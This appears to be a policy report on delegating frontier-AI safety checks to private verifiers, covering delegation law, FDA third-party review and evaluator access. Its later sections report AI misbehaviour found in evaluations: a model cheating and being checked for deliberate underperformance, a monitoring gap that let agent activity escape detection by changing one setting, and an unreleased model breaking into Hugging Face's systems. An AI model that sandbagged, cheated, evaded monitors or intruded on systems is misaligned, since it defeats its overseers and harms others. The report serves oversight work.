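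Courts disagree about whether a delegation is lawful when a government official gets involved only late in the process. A 2020 law lets a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first, the FTC could check only whether a proposed rule was consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this limited supervision unconstitutional in 2022, and Congress then let the FTC change or cancel any rule.

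Judge Duncan (2026) wrote in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the amendment solved the problem with the rules but not with their enforcement. The Authority could still investigate, demand records, search premises, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC. The FTC could reverse a fine later, but the fine took effect at once unless somebody suspended it. The Authority fined one woman $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years, and she settled before the FTC ruled. Duncan compared the system to letting car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the mayor reviewing the fines afterwards.

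The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same enforcement system in 2025. It thought later review of sanctions gave the FTC enough control, and that the FTC could write a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before acting. Both sets of challengers and the federal government have petitioned the Supreme Court for review, and the Congressional Research Service listed the petitions as pending in September 2026.

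The Fifth Circuit's objection to unsupervised enforcement seems stronger, because a company that has already obeyed an order gets little from winning an appeal. But the Sixth Circuit was right that an agency can often fix the problem with a rule. A regulator designing a new system can avoid the dispute by requiring official approval before enforcement.

This matters for a verifier's access to a developer as well as for its verdict. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs access to unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But an IVO would have much less power than the racing authority, because it couldn't fine a developer that refused access. Only the federal attorney general or the attorney general of a participating state could seek the penalty. A developer could still argue that a private firm was conducting a government investigation, but that argument would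 be weaker if an official approved any demand the developer contested.

### Would the verifier's directors be federal officers?

The Constitution's Appointments Clause governs how the federal government appoints "officers", people who hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant federal authority. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, unless Congress provides otherwise for lower-ranking officers. A private verifier's directors would normally fail this requirement because the firm chooses them.

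Courts therefore first decide whether the body is private, even if a statute calls it private. The Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government because Congress had created it to serve public objectives and the government kept permanent control over most of its board. The Fifth Circuit applied that test to the racing authority and found it private, so the clause did not apply.

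Thomas Berry (2026) argues in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that directors who hold government power must be appointed the same way as federal officers, whatever the organisation calls itself. A racing company has asked the Supreme Court to consider a similar argument. In September, Supreme Court Report, a site that analyses the Court's docket, estimated a 28% chance that the Court would take the case, compared with about 4% for an average petition.

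An established testing firm that reports to an agency is unlikely to be affected. The risk grows if Congress creates a single national verifier and gives it power over developers. The tests also conflict somewhat, because appointing a verifier's board to keep the verifier subordinate to the government makes the verifier look more like a public body.

### Is a contractor doing work reserved for officials?

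When an agency itself hires the verifier, federal contracting rules also apply. They forbid agencies to contract out "inherently governmental functions", which a 1998 statute defines as work so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must do it. The definition covers decisions that significantly affect private people's life, liberty or property. It normally excludes gathering information for officials and advising them.

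In 2011, guidance from the White House's procurement office reserved the approval of federal licences and inspections for federal employees. It listed inspection services separately, as work that contractors may do but that is close enough to reserved work that agencies should supervise it with particular care. So a contractor may inspect a developer's security and write the report, but a federal employee has to approve the inspection and any licence that depends on it.

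The guidance also warned against a contractor whose work is so extensive, or so close to the finished decision, that it effectively pre-empts the official's judgement. This is stricter than *Consumers' Research*, because the official's power to reject the work isn't enough if the contractor has left nothing to decide. An agency that only signed a complete draft approval from its contractor could satisfy the Constitution and still go against the guidance.

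These rules would matter if the Under Secretary hired a laboratory to repeat an IVO's tests. They wouldn't directly cover the IVO, because the developer hires it. This gap in protection doesn't mean the IVO's work is less important. Congress could close the gap by reserving the same approvals for officials, regardless of who pays the verifier.

### How much discretion does EU law let a private body use?

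The EU's basic rule comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, objected to the scheme's levy, and the Court of Justice annulled the decision ordering it to pay.

The Court held that an institution must delegate expressly. It can't hand over wider powers than it has, or free the recipient from duties such as giving reasons. It may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, and must be able to review their use strictly against objective criteria it has set. It may not delegate wide discretion over policy, because the recipient's choices would replace the institution's and responsibility would pass to the recipient.

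The Court has since relaxed the rule for the EU's own agencies. In 2014 it upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's emergency power to restrict short selling (betting that a price will fall). Using that power takes judgement, but legislation set detailed conditions for its use and courts could review the decisions. The Court also noted that the authority was a public body created by EU legislation, unlike the private bodies in *Meroni*, so a private verifier can't safely assume that the relaxed rule applies to it.

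A 2024 ruling on the rescue of Banco Popular, a failing Spanish bank, shows how the Commission can use another body's work. An EU agency wrote the rescue plan, but the Court held that the plan became binding only when the Commission endorsed it. The Commission was responsible for the choices in the plan because it could have objected to them.

Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission under Article 92 of the AI Act fit these limits well, because the Act expressly provides for them and the Commission decides how to act on their findings. Letting an expert decide how much catastrophic risk Europeans should accept would be much harder to defend, because *Meroni* forbids an institution to delegate that kind of policy discretion.

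### When is certification only a technical task?

Two other rulings by the Court of Justice concern whether private certifiers exercise official authority. They help show where technical work ends and official authority begins, though neither decides what an EU institution may delegate.

In *Commission v Portugal* (2009), Portugal defended its restrictions on which companies could inspect vehicles. It argued that inspectors exercised official authority, which EU treaties exempt from the freedom to set up a business in another member state. The Court rejected this argument because the decision to certify a car essentially recorded the results of a technical test, the state supervised the inspectors directly, and the inspectors had no powers of coercion.

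*LG v Rina* (C-641/18, 2020) arose from the 2006 sinking of the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio '98* in the Red Sea, which killed more than a thousand people. Survivors and victims' relatives sued the Rina companies, which had classified and certified the ship for Panama. The companies claimed immunity because they had acted for a state. The Court held that an Italian court could hear the case as an ordinary civil claim if it found that the companies had not used public powers. Losing a certificate could keep a ship in port, but the Court attributed that to the legal penalty for sailing without one rather than to any decision-making power of the certifier.

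By the same reasoning, a verifier that measures a safeguard against a published limit probably exercises no official authority, even if a model can't go on sale without its certificate. A government would then find it hard to reserve the work for domestic firms, and people harmed by a careless certificate could sue the verifier without it being able to claim state immunity. The comparison fails if the verifier chooses the limit, because Portugal's inspectors didn't decide how many road deaths were acceptable.

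### Applying the tests to three designs

The table gives the likely result for three common ways to use a verifier. No court has ruled on any of them for AI safety frameworks.

| Design | US federal law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier reports facts and an official decides | Safe | Safe |
| The developer needs the verifier's pass before release | Contestable, unless an official can overrule a refusal before it takes effect | Defensible for a technical test against set criteria; probably unlawful if the Commission lets the verifier decide what risk is acceptable |
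| The agency normally adopts the verifier's finding | Probably constitutional, but open to challenge under the agency's statute if nobody examines the finding | Contestable unless the Commission examines the finding and takes responsibility for it |

**Reporting facts.** Having the verifier report facts is the easiest design to defend, but the agency has to ask a factual question. It can safely ask whether the developer ran the tests listed in its framework. If it asks whether the developer tested enough, the verifier has to choose a standard, much as the state commissions chose how to define a market. The agency can keep that choice by setting the standard first or by treating the verifier's answer as advice.

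**Requiring a pass.** A law could forbid a release until a licensed verifier confirms that no more than 5% of expert attackers can defeat a safeguard within a week. The legislature would make the policy choice, and the verifier would run the test. American law already has arrangements much like this. For example, manufacturers must have an approved laboratory test many children's products against federal safety rules before selling them.

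Suppose instead that the verifier must confirm that the model's risk is acceptable. If it refuses, a private firm has used its own view of acceptable risk to stop a company from selling a product. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, a later appeal to an agency may not fix this problem, although the Sixth Circuit might accept it. Congress could make the design much safer legally by treating the refusal as a recommendation that an official must confirm, change or reject within a few days.

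Lawsuits are more likely to expose verifiers that are too strict than those that are too lenient. A developer can easily show a court what it lost when a verifier wrongly refused it, but someone who fears that a verifier wrongly passed a dangerous model will usually struggle to show the personal, concrete injury that federal courts require. A regulator therefore needs other ways to identify lenient verifiers.

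When an agency normally adopts the verifier's finding, *Consumers' Research* protects the arrangement from the most serious constitutional objection. But if Congress has told the agency to determine whether a framework is sufficient, the D.C. Circuit's warning about rubber-stamping still applies. Courts can also set aside an agency decision that lacks a reasoned explanation, and the verifier's finding alone may not provide one, particularly if the developer or a critic raised a serious objection that nobody answered.

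Even if a regulator can lawfully approve a private body's findings without reviewing them, doing so is a poor way to supervise catastrophic risk. The phone subsidy case concerned estimates of costs and revenues, and the FCC could correct a bad forecast in a later quarter. An AI regulator can't fix a bad assessment by revising it later if the model's weights are already public. The legal power to reject findings also helps only if the regulator has staff who can tell which ones to reject.

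The FRONTIER Act's assessment of the largest developers looks fairly safe under the American tests, largely because an IVO's conclusion has little legal force and only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model. If the Under Secretary made every IVO recommendation binding by rule, the Act would reduce risk more but would also be easier to challenge in court. A rule that made a recommendation binding only after an official approved it would avoid most of the added legal risk.

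A verifier working inside a company could be the first to see that a model was helping someone attack a power grid. Letting the verifier shut the model down would save time and might be the wise choice in an emergency, but it may be harder to defend legally because it would give a private firm the kind of unsupervised enforcement power that the Fifth Circuit rejected. The FRONTIER Act instead leaves the shutdown order to the Secretary, but allows the IVO up to 72 hours to refer the danger. Congress could require an immediate referral and an on-call official to respond to it, which would remove most of the delay and keep the decision with the government.

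## Deciding which checks to hand over

Delegating a check may be unwise even when the law allows it. Delegation works best when a check has a clear right answer and the regulator can easily repeat it. But regulators most need outside help with checks that have neither feature, such as attacking a safeguard to see whether it holds.

Three works help in deciding which checks to delegate. *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (Recommendation 2012-7) lists what an agency should consider before it lets private bodies assess compliance. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, issued it in 2012. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine high-risk settings and applies the results to AI. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager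 and colleagues) covers who should design new tests of AI models.

### What other high-risk industries do

Eight of the nine cases are American, including aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms. Stein and colleagues rated each case's "criticality", which rises with the severity and uncertainty of the possible harm, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved. They then looked at how much of the auditing the public bodies did themselves.

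Public bodies were heavily involved in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, where criticality was high. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and the public body judged only the auditors. From this pattern, they derived a three-step procedure:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor appointed by one.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could build them. A large volume of audits favours private firms.
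3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match those needs.

For AI, they therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in model tests that concern critical risks, use sensitive information or require access to a model's inner workings. There are few frontier developers, so the number of such tests might be manageable. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmark tests.

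The study is weaker evidence than its systematic procedure suggests. It describes who does the auditing in each industry but doesn't measure whether the auditing works, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the ratings are also crude. For example, they measured public concern about an industry by counting news search results. The nine cases show where governments have wanted direct control, but they don't show whether that control made people safer.

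A more useful point may be their observation that in several of these industries, including aviation and life sciences, public bodies first learned from continued access to companies' information. This helped them write standard guidelines, and private auditors later took over some of the work. A regulator that delegates a new kind of test before running any itself skips the stage where it would have learned what good work looks like.

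### Six conditions for delegating a check

Together, the three works support six conditions:

1. Someone can write down the criterion in advance.
2. A second checker would reach the same result.
3. Someone can find an error and reverse its effects.
4. Competent verifiers exist.
5. The regulator can review the work.
6. The verifier can protect secret or security-sensitive material.

A written criterion keeps the policy choice with the regulator. According to ACUS, agencies generally give private assessors technical tasks and keep their regulatory authority. The assessors check whether a product or company meets what international standards call "specified requirements". Without a specified requirement, the regulator will also struggle to show that a verifier did a bad job, because it has no standard to judge the work against. Stein and colleagues would let developers choose their own auditors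 only where the risks are well understood and the testing procedure is standard.

**Agreement between checkers** matters because a regulator that receives a surprising result needs to know whether the verifier was careless. If two good teams often disagree, repeating the check won't show this, and developers have a reason to choose the more lenient team. Thurnherr and colleagues think a test is easier to trust if it is documented, follows existing standards or has been replicated by other researchers. They suggest asking whether a public body would notice if a privately designed test didn't work, and how long that would take.

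**Reversibility** affects how much harm a mistake does. ACUS recommends more rigour and independence where noncompliance would be more dangerous. For a frontier model, the danger also depends on how the developer releases it. A company can withdraw a wrongly approved model from its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published. A regulator could therefore reasonably delegate a check for a model that stays on the company's servers and keep the same check for one whose weights will be published.

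The supply of competent verifiers varies by subject. ACUS tells agencies to consider whether a well-functioning market for verifiers could develop, how long that would take and what it would cost small businesses. Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who is capable of designing a test, then who is suitable. They note that few people can design biosecurity evaluations well. Supply can grow. For example, Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. However, a practice that a developer helped to create may struggle to look independent.

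An agency should budget for **its own review of assessments** before it delegates anything. ACUS treats oversight as a duty and suggests auditing a number of assessments each year, or buying products in shops and testing them. An AI regulator could test a public chatbot in the same way, but not a model that a company uses only internally.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if it took a large part in frontier AI audits. They based this on staffing at other regulators, adjusted for the size of each industry. Nuclear cybersecurity implies 1,250 to 2,000 people, while medical devices imply 100 to 200. Few governments seem close to having such staff. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions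 but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance.

**Secrecy** can rule out private verifiers altogether, because some laws forbid agencies to share the information verifiers would need. But regulators can exaggerate this problem. Thurnherr and colleagues would have public bodies design the tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, which may need classified information and deep access to the model. The public bodies would fund outside groups to study whether a model helps people use information that is already public. Much biological testing is of the second kind, such as checking whether a model can help someone fix a failed laboratory procedure.

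Thurnherr and colleagues also use criteria that these six conditions only partly cover. For each risk, they consider the expertise needed, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency of the test and whether the designer has a strong incentive to prevent the harm. For each method, they consider model access, cost, technical skill and how easily others can verify the result. Urgency can override most of the other criteria. If serious harm may be close and no adequate test exists, they want whoever can design one fastest to do so, even if that is the developer.

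### Why a verifier might cut corners

An economic model explains why the first condition matters so much. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny ask when a government should hire a contractor and when it should use its own employees. They assume that no contract can specify everything about a service. Whoever runs the service can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which also lowers quality, and effort *i* into improving quality:

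- Benefit to the public = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)
- Cost of the service = C₀ − c(e)

Here, c(e) is the money saved by cutting costs, b(e) is the quality lost as a result, and β(i) is the value of the improvements. B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost if nobody makes either kind of effort.

Cost-cutting benefits society only while the savings from an extra unit of effort exceed the value of that effort plus the lost quality, so the best stopping point is where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. A contractor keeps the savings but doesn't bear the loss of quality, so it cuts too far, stopping only where c′(e) = 1. It also does too little to improve quality, because it has to bargain with the government for extra payment and receives only half the value of each improvement. A public manager needs approval for either kind of change and receives an even smaller share of the gains, so has less reason to attempt them.

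Contracting out therefore does worst where the contract can't specify quality and lowering it saves a lot of money. It does better where a contract or competition protects quality, or where new ideas matter most. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny found the argument for publicly run prisons reasonably persuasive, partly because a contract can't fully control how guards use force.

A verifier's effort raises a similar problem. Suppose a verifier is paid a fixed fee to attack a biological safeguard for four weeks. The contract can specify the number of testers and the hours they work, but not how inventive they are. The verifier could save $150,000 by using beginners instead of experienced attackers. Suppose also that the safeguard has a serious weakness, which experienced attackers would have a 60% chance of finding and beginners a 30% chance, and that missing it would cost the public $10 million on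 average. Using beginners would then raise the public's expected loss by $3 million. Either team, if it missed the weakness, could truthfully report that it had attacked the safeguard for four weeks and found nothing.

The verifier would gain much less by skimping on a compliance check, because skipping a few approval emails saves little work. The contract can also require a copy of every record, so anyone who repeats the check would notice what was missing.

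The model assumes that the government is the customer and wants good work, whereas a developer that pays for its own assessment may be happy with less effort. On the other hand, the model leaves out the risk that a verifier loses its reputation by missing something obvious. That deterrent is fairly weak for catastrophic risks, because a bad verifier could go years without a disaster exposing its work.

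The model also supports using private teams, because public employees get little reward for the inventiveness needed to find new ways around a safeguard. The regulator can confirm a reported weakness by repeating the attack, but the reliability of a report that finds no weaknesses depends almost entirely on effort the regulator can't see. Regulators should therefore be much more willing to use private teams to look for weaknesses than to rely on them to certify that none exist.

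### How delegation works for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used private reviewers since a pilot in 1996. Before selling many low- and moderate-risk devices, a manufacturer must submit a "510(k)", which argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer can send the 510(k) to an accredited private reviewer, which examines it and sends the FDA a recommendation. About half of all 510(k)s are eligible for this review, according to the FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program*. The manufacturer pays the reviewer and owes the FDA no fee.

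The FDA makes the final decision, and by law has 30 days to do so. FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program and Third Party Emergency Use Authorization Review* (2024) explains which devices qualify, and its rules resemble several of the six conditions. The highest-risk class is never eligible. A reviewer that wants to assess permanent implants or life-sustaining devices must give a detailed public health justification. The FDA also considers whether:

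- it understands the type of device well
- private reviewers can get the information they need
- the review requires expertise from several fields
- devices already in use have shown safety problems

The FDA stopped letting third-party reviewers assess duodenoscopes, the flexible tubes doctors use to examine the upper intestine, because of safety problems with cleaning them for reuse. It also tells third-party reviewers to watch for manufacturers that approach several reviewers looking for an easy recommendation.

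During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA hired an outside organisation to review more than a hundred requests for emergency authorisation of diagnostic tests. The FDA gave the contractor kinds of test that its own staff had already reviewed often enough to understand, and concentrated those staff on new uses, such as home tests. Stein and colleagues found that delegation also followed in-house experience elsewhere, but the process took longer than the few years it took at the FDA.

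#### How often the FDA repeats the work

For many types of device, FDA staff used to repeat the private reviewer's entire review, so using private reviewers saved no time. The FDA attributed this partly to a law that, until 2017, made some complex devices eligible for private review and excluded some simple ones. Private reviewers also lacked the FDA's confidential databases and the training and mentoring its staff received. The agency aimed for at least 85% of these submissions to need no substantive second review by the end of the 2021 financial year.

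The FDA planned to use each reviewer's record to decide how much of their work to repeat. It would repeat all of a new reviewer's early work. Once enough of that work had proved as good as the agency's own, staff would accept several submissions between audits, and more if the quality held up. After a bad result, the FDA could go back to repeating everything. The 2024 guidance still describes ending routine repetition as an objective, and the FDA's performance report doesn't give the share of submissions that staff review again.

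#### What the figures show

The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* covers October 2022 to March 2026. In that time, 233 submissions reached an outcome, all with a favourable recommendation from a third-party reviewer. The FDA cleared 203 and refused 9, and most of the others were withdrawn. It therefore disagreed with the reviewer in about 4% of the cases it decided. It also made about one request for more information for every four submissions.

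These figures are weak evidence of how strict the reviewers are. Manufacturers may fix problems or give up before a reviewer sends anything to the FDA, which would explain why none of the recommendations was unfavourable. High agreement is also weak evidence of quality, because an agency that has stopped repeating the reviewers' work will usually agree with them. To measure quality, the FDA would have to review a random sample from scratch and publish the results.

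Manufacturers have made little use of the programme. The FDA accepted 77 third-party submissions in the 2023 financial year, 68 in 2024 and 67 in 2025. These totals are slightly below the earlier average of about 81 a year, based on the 406 submissions that In Compliance Magazine reported over 60 months. *Third-party reviews of 510(k) applications trending nearly flat since 2018* (McCarty, 2022) described the effect on the FDA's workload as modest. Accrediting more verifiers also doesn't necessarily create a competitive market. The performance report lists nine review organisations, but two of them handled 244 of the 255 submissions accepted since October 2022.

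The FDA had major advantages over an AI regulator. Its reviewers compare each device with one already on sale, and Stein and colleagues put its medical device auditing staff at about 1,200. The FDA still spent years repeating private reviewers' work because it couldn't rely on them. A new AI office with a few dozen specialists and no proven earlier system to compare new ones with should expect to repeat a large share of its verifiers' technical work at first.

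### Scoring the six questions

The matrix applies the conditions to a regulator with few technical specialists in late 2026. "Yes" means a condition mostly holds. The scores are judgements, and some would be different for a regulator with more staff or a narrower law.

| Question | Written criterion | Checkers agree | Errors reversible | Verifiers exist | Regulator can review | Secrets protected |
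|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the framework contain the required elements? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the developer keep its promises? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Were the tests sound? | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Do the safeguards work? | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
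| What should follow in law? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Checking for **required elements** meets every condition for delegation if the list of elements is clear. A regulator can test the list by having two readers apply it to the same framework. If they disagree about more than one or two items, the regulator should rewrite the list before delegating the check.

**Promises** vary, so the regulator should sort them one by one, by asking whether a record would show that the developer had broken the promise. If a record would show this, for example through a missed deadline or a missing approval, a verifier can check it, and an official can later inspect the same record without knowing virology. If there is no such record, as with a promise to take reasonable care, the verifier should describe what the developer did and let an official decide whether it was enough. The score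 for secrets is only "partly" because some of the records describe security systems.

**Tests** are easier to rerun than to judge, so they only partly meet the conditions on criteria and agreement. Before relying on a verifier, a regulator could give it a past test with a known flaw, such as careless prompting, and see whether it finds the flaw. A regulator without specialists can't prepare that exercise or assess the answer, so tests score "no" on review. It could delegate the rerun now, but should get a second opinion on the test's quality.

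**Safeguards** score worse on agreement because a better team might find a weakness that the first one missed. The regulator could ask the developer to plant a weakness in a copy of the safeguard without telling the verifier. A verifier that misses it shouldn't be trusted when it reports that a real safeguard is sound. Finding it is only weak evidence that the verifier is reliable, since real weaknesses may be harder to spot. Errors are only partly reversible because nobody can recall published weights.

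**Acceptable risk** fails the first three conditions. It fails the first two because the answer depends on values as well as evidence. It fails the third because errors are very hard to find. If a verifier accepts a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of catastrophe, a year without a catastrophe gives almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right. Specialists can help estimate the danger, so it partly meets the condition about verifiers.

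**Legal consequences** score surprisingly well, because competent lawyers are plentiful and courts can correct mistakes. But the conditions only show whether someone else could do the work. An official should decide any question whose answer would impose a penalty or change someone's rights, whatever the scores. ACUS makes the same reservation about inherently governmental work.

Better standards and more public specialists would improve different scores:

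| Question | With better standards | With more public specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer keep its promises? | Written criterion and agreement rise to "yes" | No change |
| Were the tests sound? | Written criterion and agreement rise to "yes" | Review rises to "yes" |
| Do the safeguards work? | Written criterion rises to "yes", agreement to "partly" | Review rises to "partly" |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | No change | Review rises to "yes" |

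Clearer rules for writing frameworks would make the promises in them easier to check. A standard for tests could fix the prompts, settings and scoring, and specify which tests are good enough for which dangers, though it would need frequent revision. A standard for safeguards could set a minimum level of skill and effort for the attackers who test them. This would make two teams' results more comparable, but the teams might still find different weaknesses.

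More specialists would let the regulator repeat tests and question a verifier's reasoning. The rating for safeguards would rise only to "partly" because public attackers can miss things too. If the regulator can afford only one improvement at first, it should probably hire the specialists, since they can help write the standards and will notice when the standards go out of date. Neither improvement would establish how much risk is acceptable.

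## What verifiers can establish with their access and methods

Even a skilled verifier can't support conclusions beyond what the developer lets it see. Three weeks of testing a finished model can show how the model behaved in those tests, but not whether employees follow the framework, whether the company runs a more capable model internally, or whether the safeguards were working last month. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators have only tested models before release through an API (a software interface for sending prompts and receiving answers).

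### What a verifier needs to see

To judge whether a developer's tests were sound, a verifier needs to be able to turn off the model's safeguards and read the records of those tests. The version that customers will use refuses many dangerous requests, so testing only that version may reveal little about what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The records may show that the developer's testers made only a weak effort.

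A model's written reasoning can also reveal that the model is holding back. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review that reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading, though such a checklist is reliable only if the company answers it accurately.

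To test a safeguard properly, verifiers need to see it working with the systems around it. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found that it covered only activity labelled by Anthropic's systems as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing a single setting gave an AI agent's activity a different label, and the monitoring then missed it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester with only a copy of the monitor could have measured how much bad behaviour it caught and still not known that some behaviour never reached it.

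Verifiers need the widest access to assess risks from a company's internal use of AI. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a check just before release may never cover such a model. Verifiers have to see which models employees use, what tools and passwords the models' agents have, and who looks at the alerts when an agent misbehaves.

To check promises, a verifier mostly needs documents, interviews and logs, and it should compare them with one another. Employees may hold back in interviews or move sensitive discussions to channels the verifier can't see. A court can also order a verifier to hand over documents it has received. As Charnock and colleagues recount, a federal court made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer's lawyers may therefore resist sharing board minutes or incident reports even when the managers are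 willing.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outside assessments should work, what they should cover or how assessors should disclose the results. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that a developer should grant requests for more or explain its refusal. This seems better than a fixed list of what developers must provide, because a verifier often can't know what it needs until it has started. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a legal right to unredacted records, but today a verifier has to negotiate for them.

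### Four levels of assurance

Two verifiers can both report that they "found no evidence" of a danger, even if one spent a few weeks prompting the model and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such assessments. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time | Access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss | Cost |
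|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; safety cases; interviews across departments | The company's test results reproduce, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the verifier didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
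| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full; authority to examine any system or decision | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware up; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

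The levels differ mainly in how far the verifier must trust the company. At AAL-1, the verifier accepts most of what the company says without checking it. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself, but assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it. Only AAL-4 would satisfy someone who expected the company to cheat whenever it could.

The scale also shows that some legal duties need more access than others. AAL-1 access can support a narrow answer about a model's abilities, but a verifier must be able to compare documents with practice to check whether a developer kept its promises. If a law required an opinion on compliance but secured only AAL-1 access, that opinion would cover only the company's documents.

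In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. The levels draw on auditing practice in other fields and describe what each kind of audit ought to catch, rather than measured success rates.

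At least one review since then has gone beyond AAL-1. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The review resembles AAL-2 in length and in access to people and records. But METR investigated only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, while AAL-2 also covers the company's practices more broadly.

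### Reviewers inside the company

METR's work at Anthropic is an example of **embedded assessment**, in which evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. Other industries have used the idea for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant.

Having evaluators work on site can improve security as well as access. A developer that lets evaluators connect remotely has to send credentials over the internet, where an attacker could steal them. In its own offices, the developer can issue the evaluators' laptops, log what they do and check what they take away.

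The evaluators can also follow up when something looks wrong. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the models had behaved. They had planned two days, but OpenAI agreed to more visits so they could fix weaknesses in earlier drafts of their report. They also asked for a fuller set of transcripts than OpenAI had first provided.

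That investigation was still quite limited. Working in the developer's office doesn't guarantee deep access, and the evaluators couldn't send prompts to the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

#### Anthropic's two arrangements

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its models, test safeguards and assess alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic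 is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code. Accenture therefore has a business relationship with Anthropic to protect, in addition to its evaluation fees.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. It also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as an evaluator and said that Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people and that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace.

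METR will publish its own results, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

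#### The risk to independence

An evaluator who shares an office with the people under review may start to see problems as they do, and may soften a finding to keep their cooperation. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that long-term proximity could weaken independence, and suggest that the evaluator's colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the findings. Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly that if embedded work became the normal form of evaluation, on terms set by developers, evaluators would come to serve developers' needs rather than the public's.

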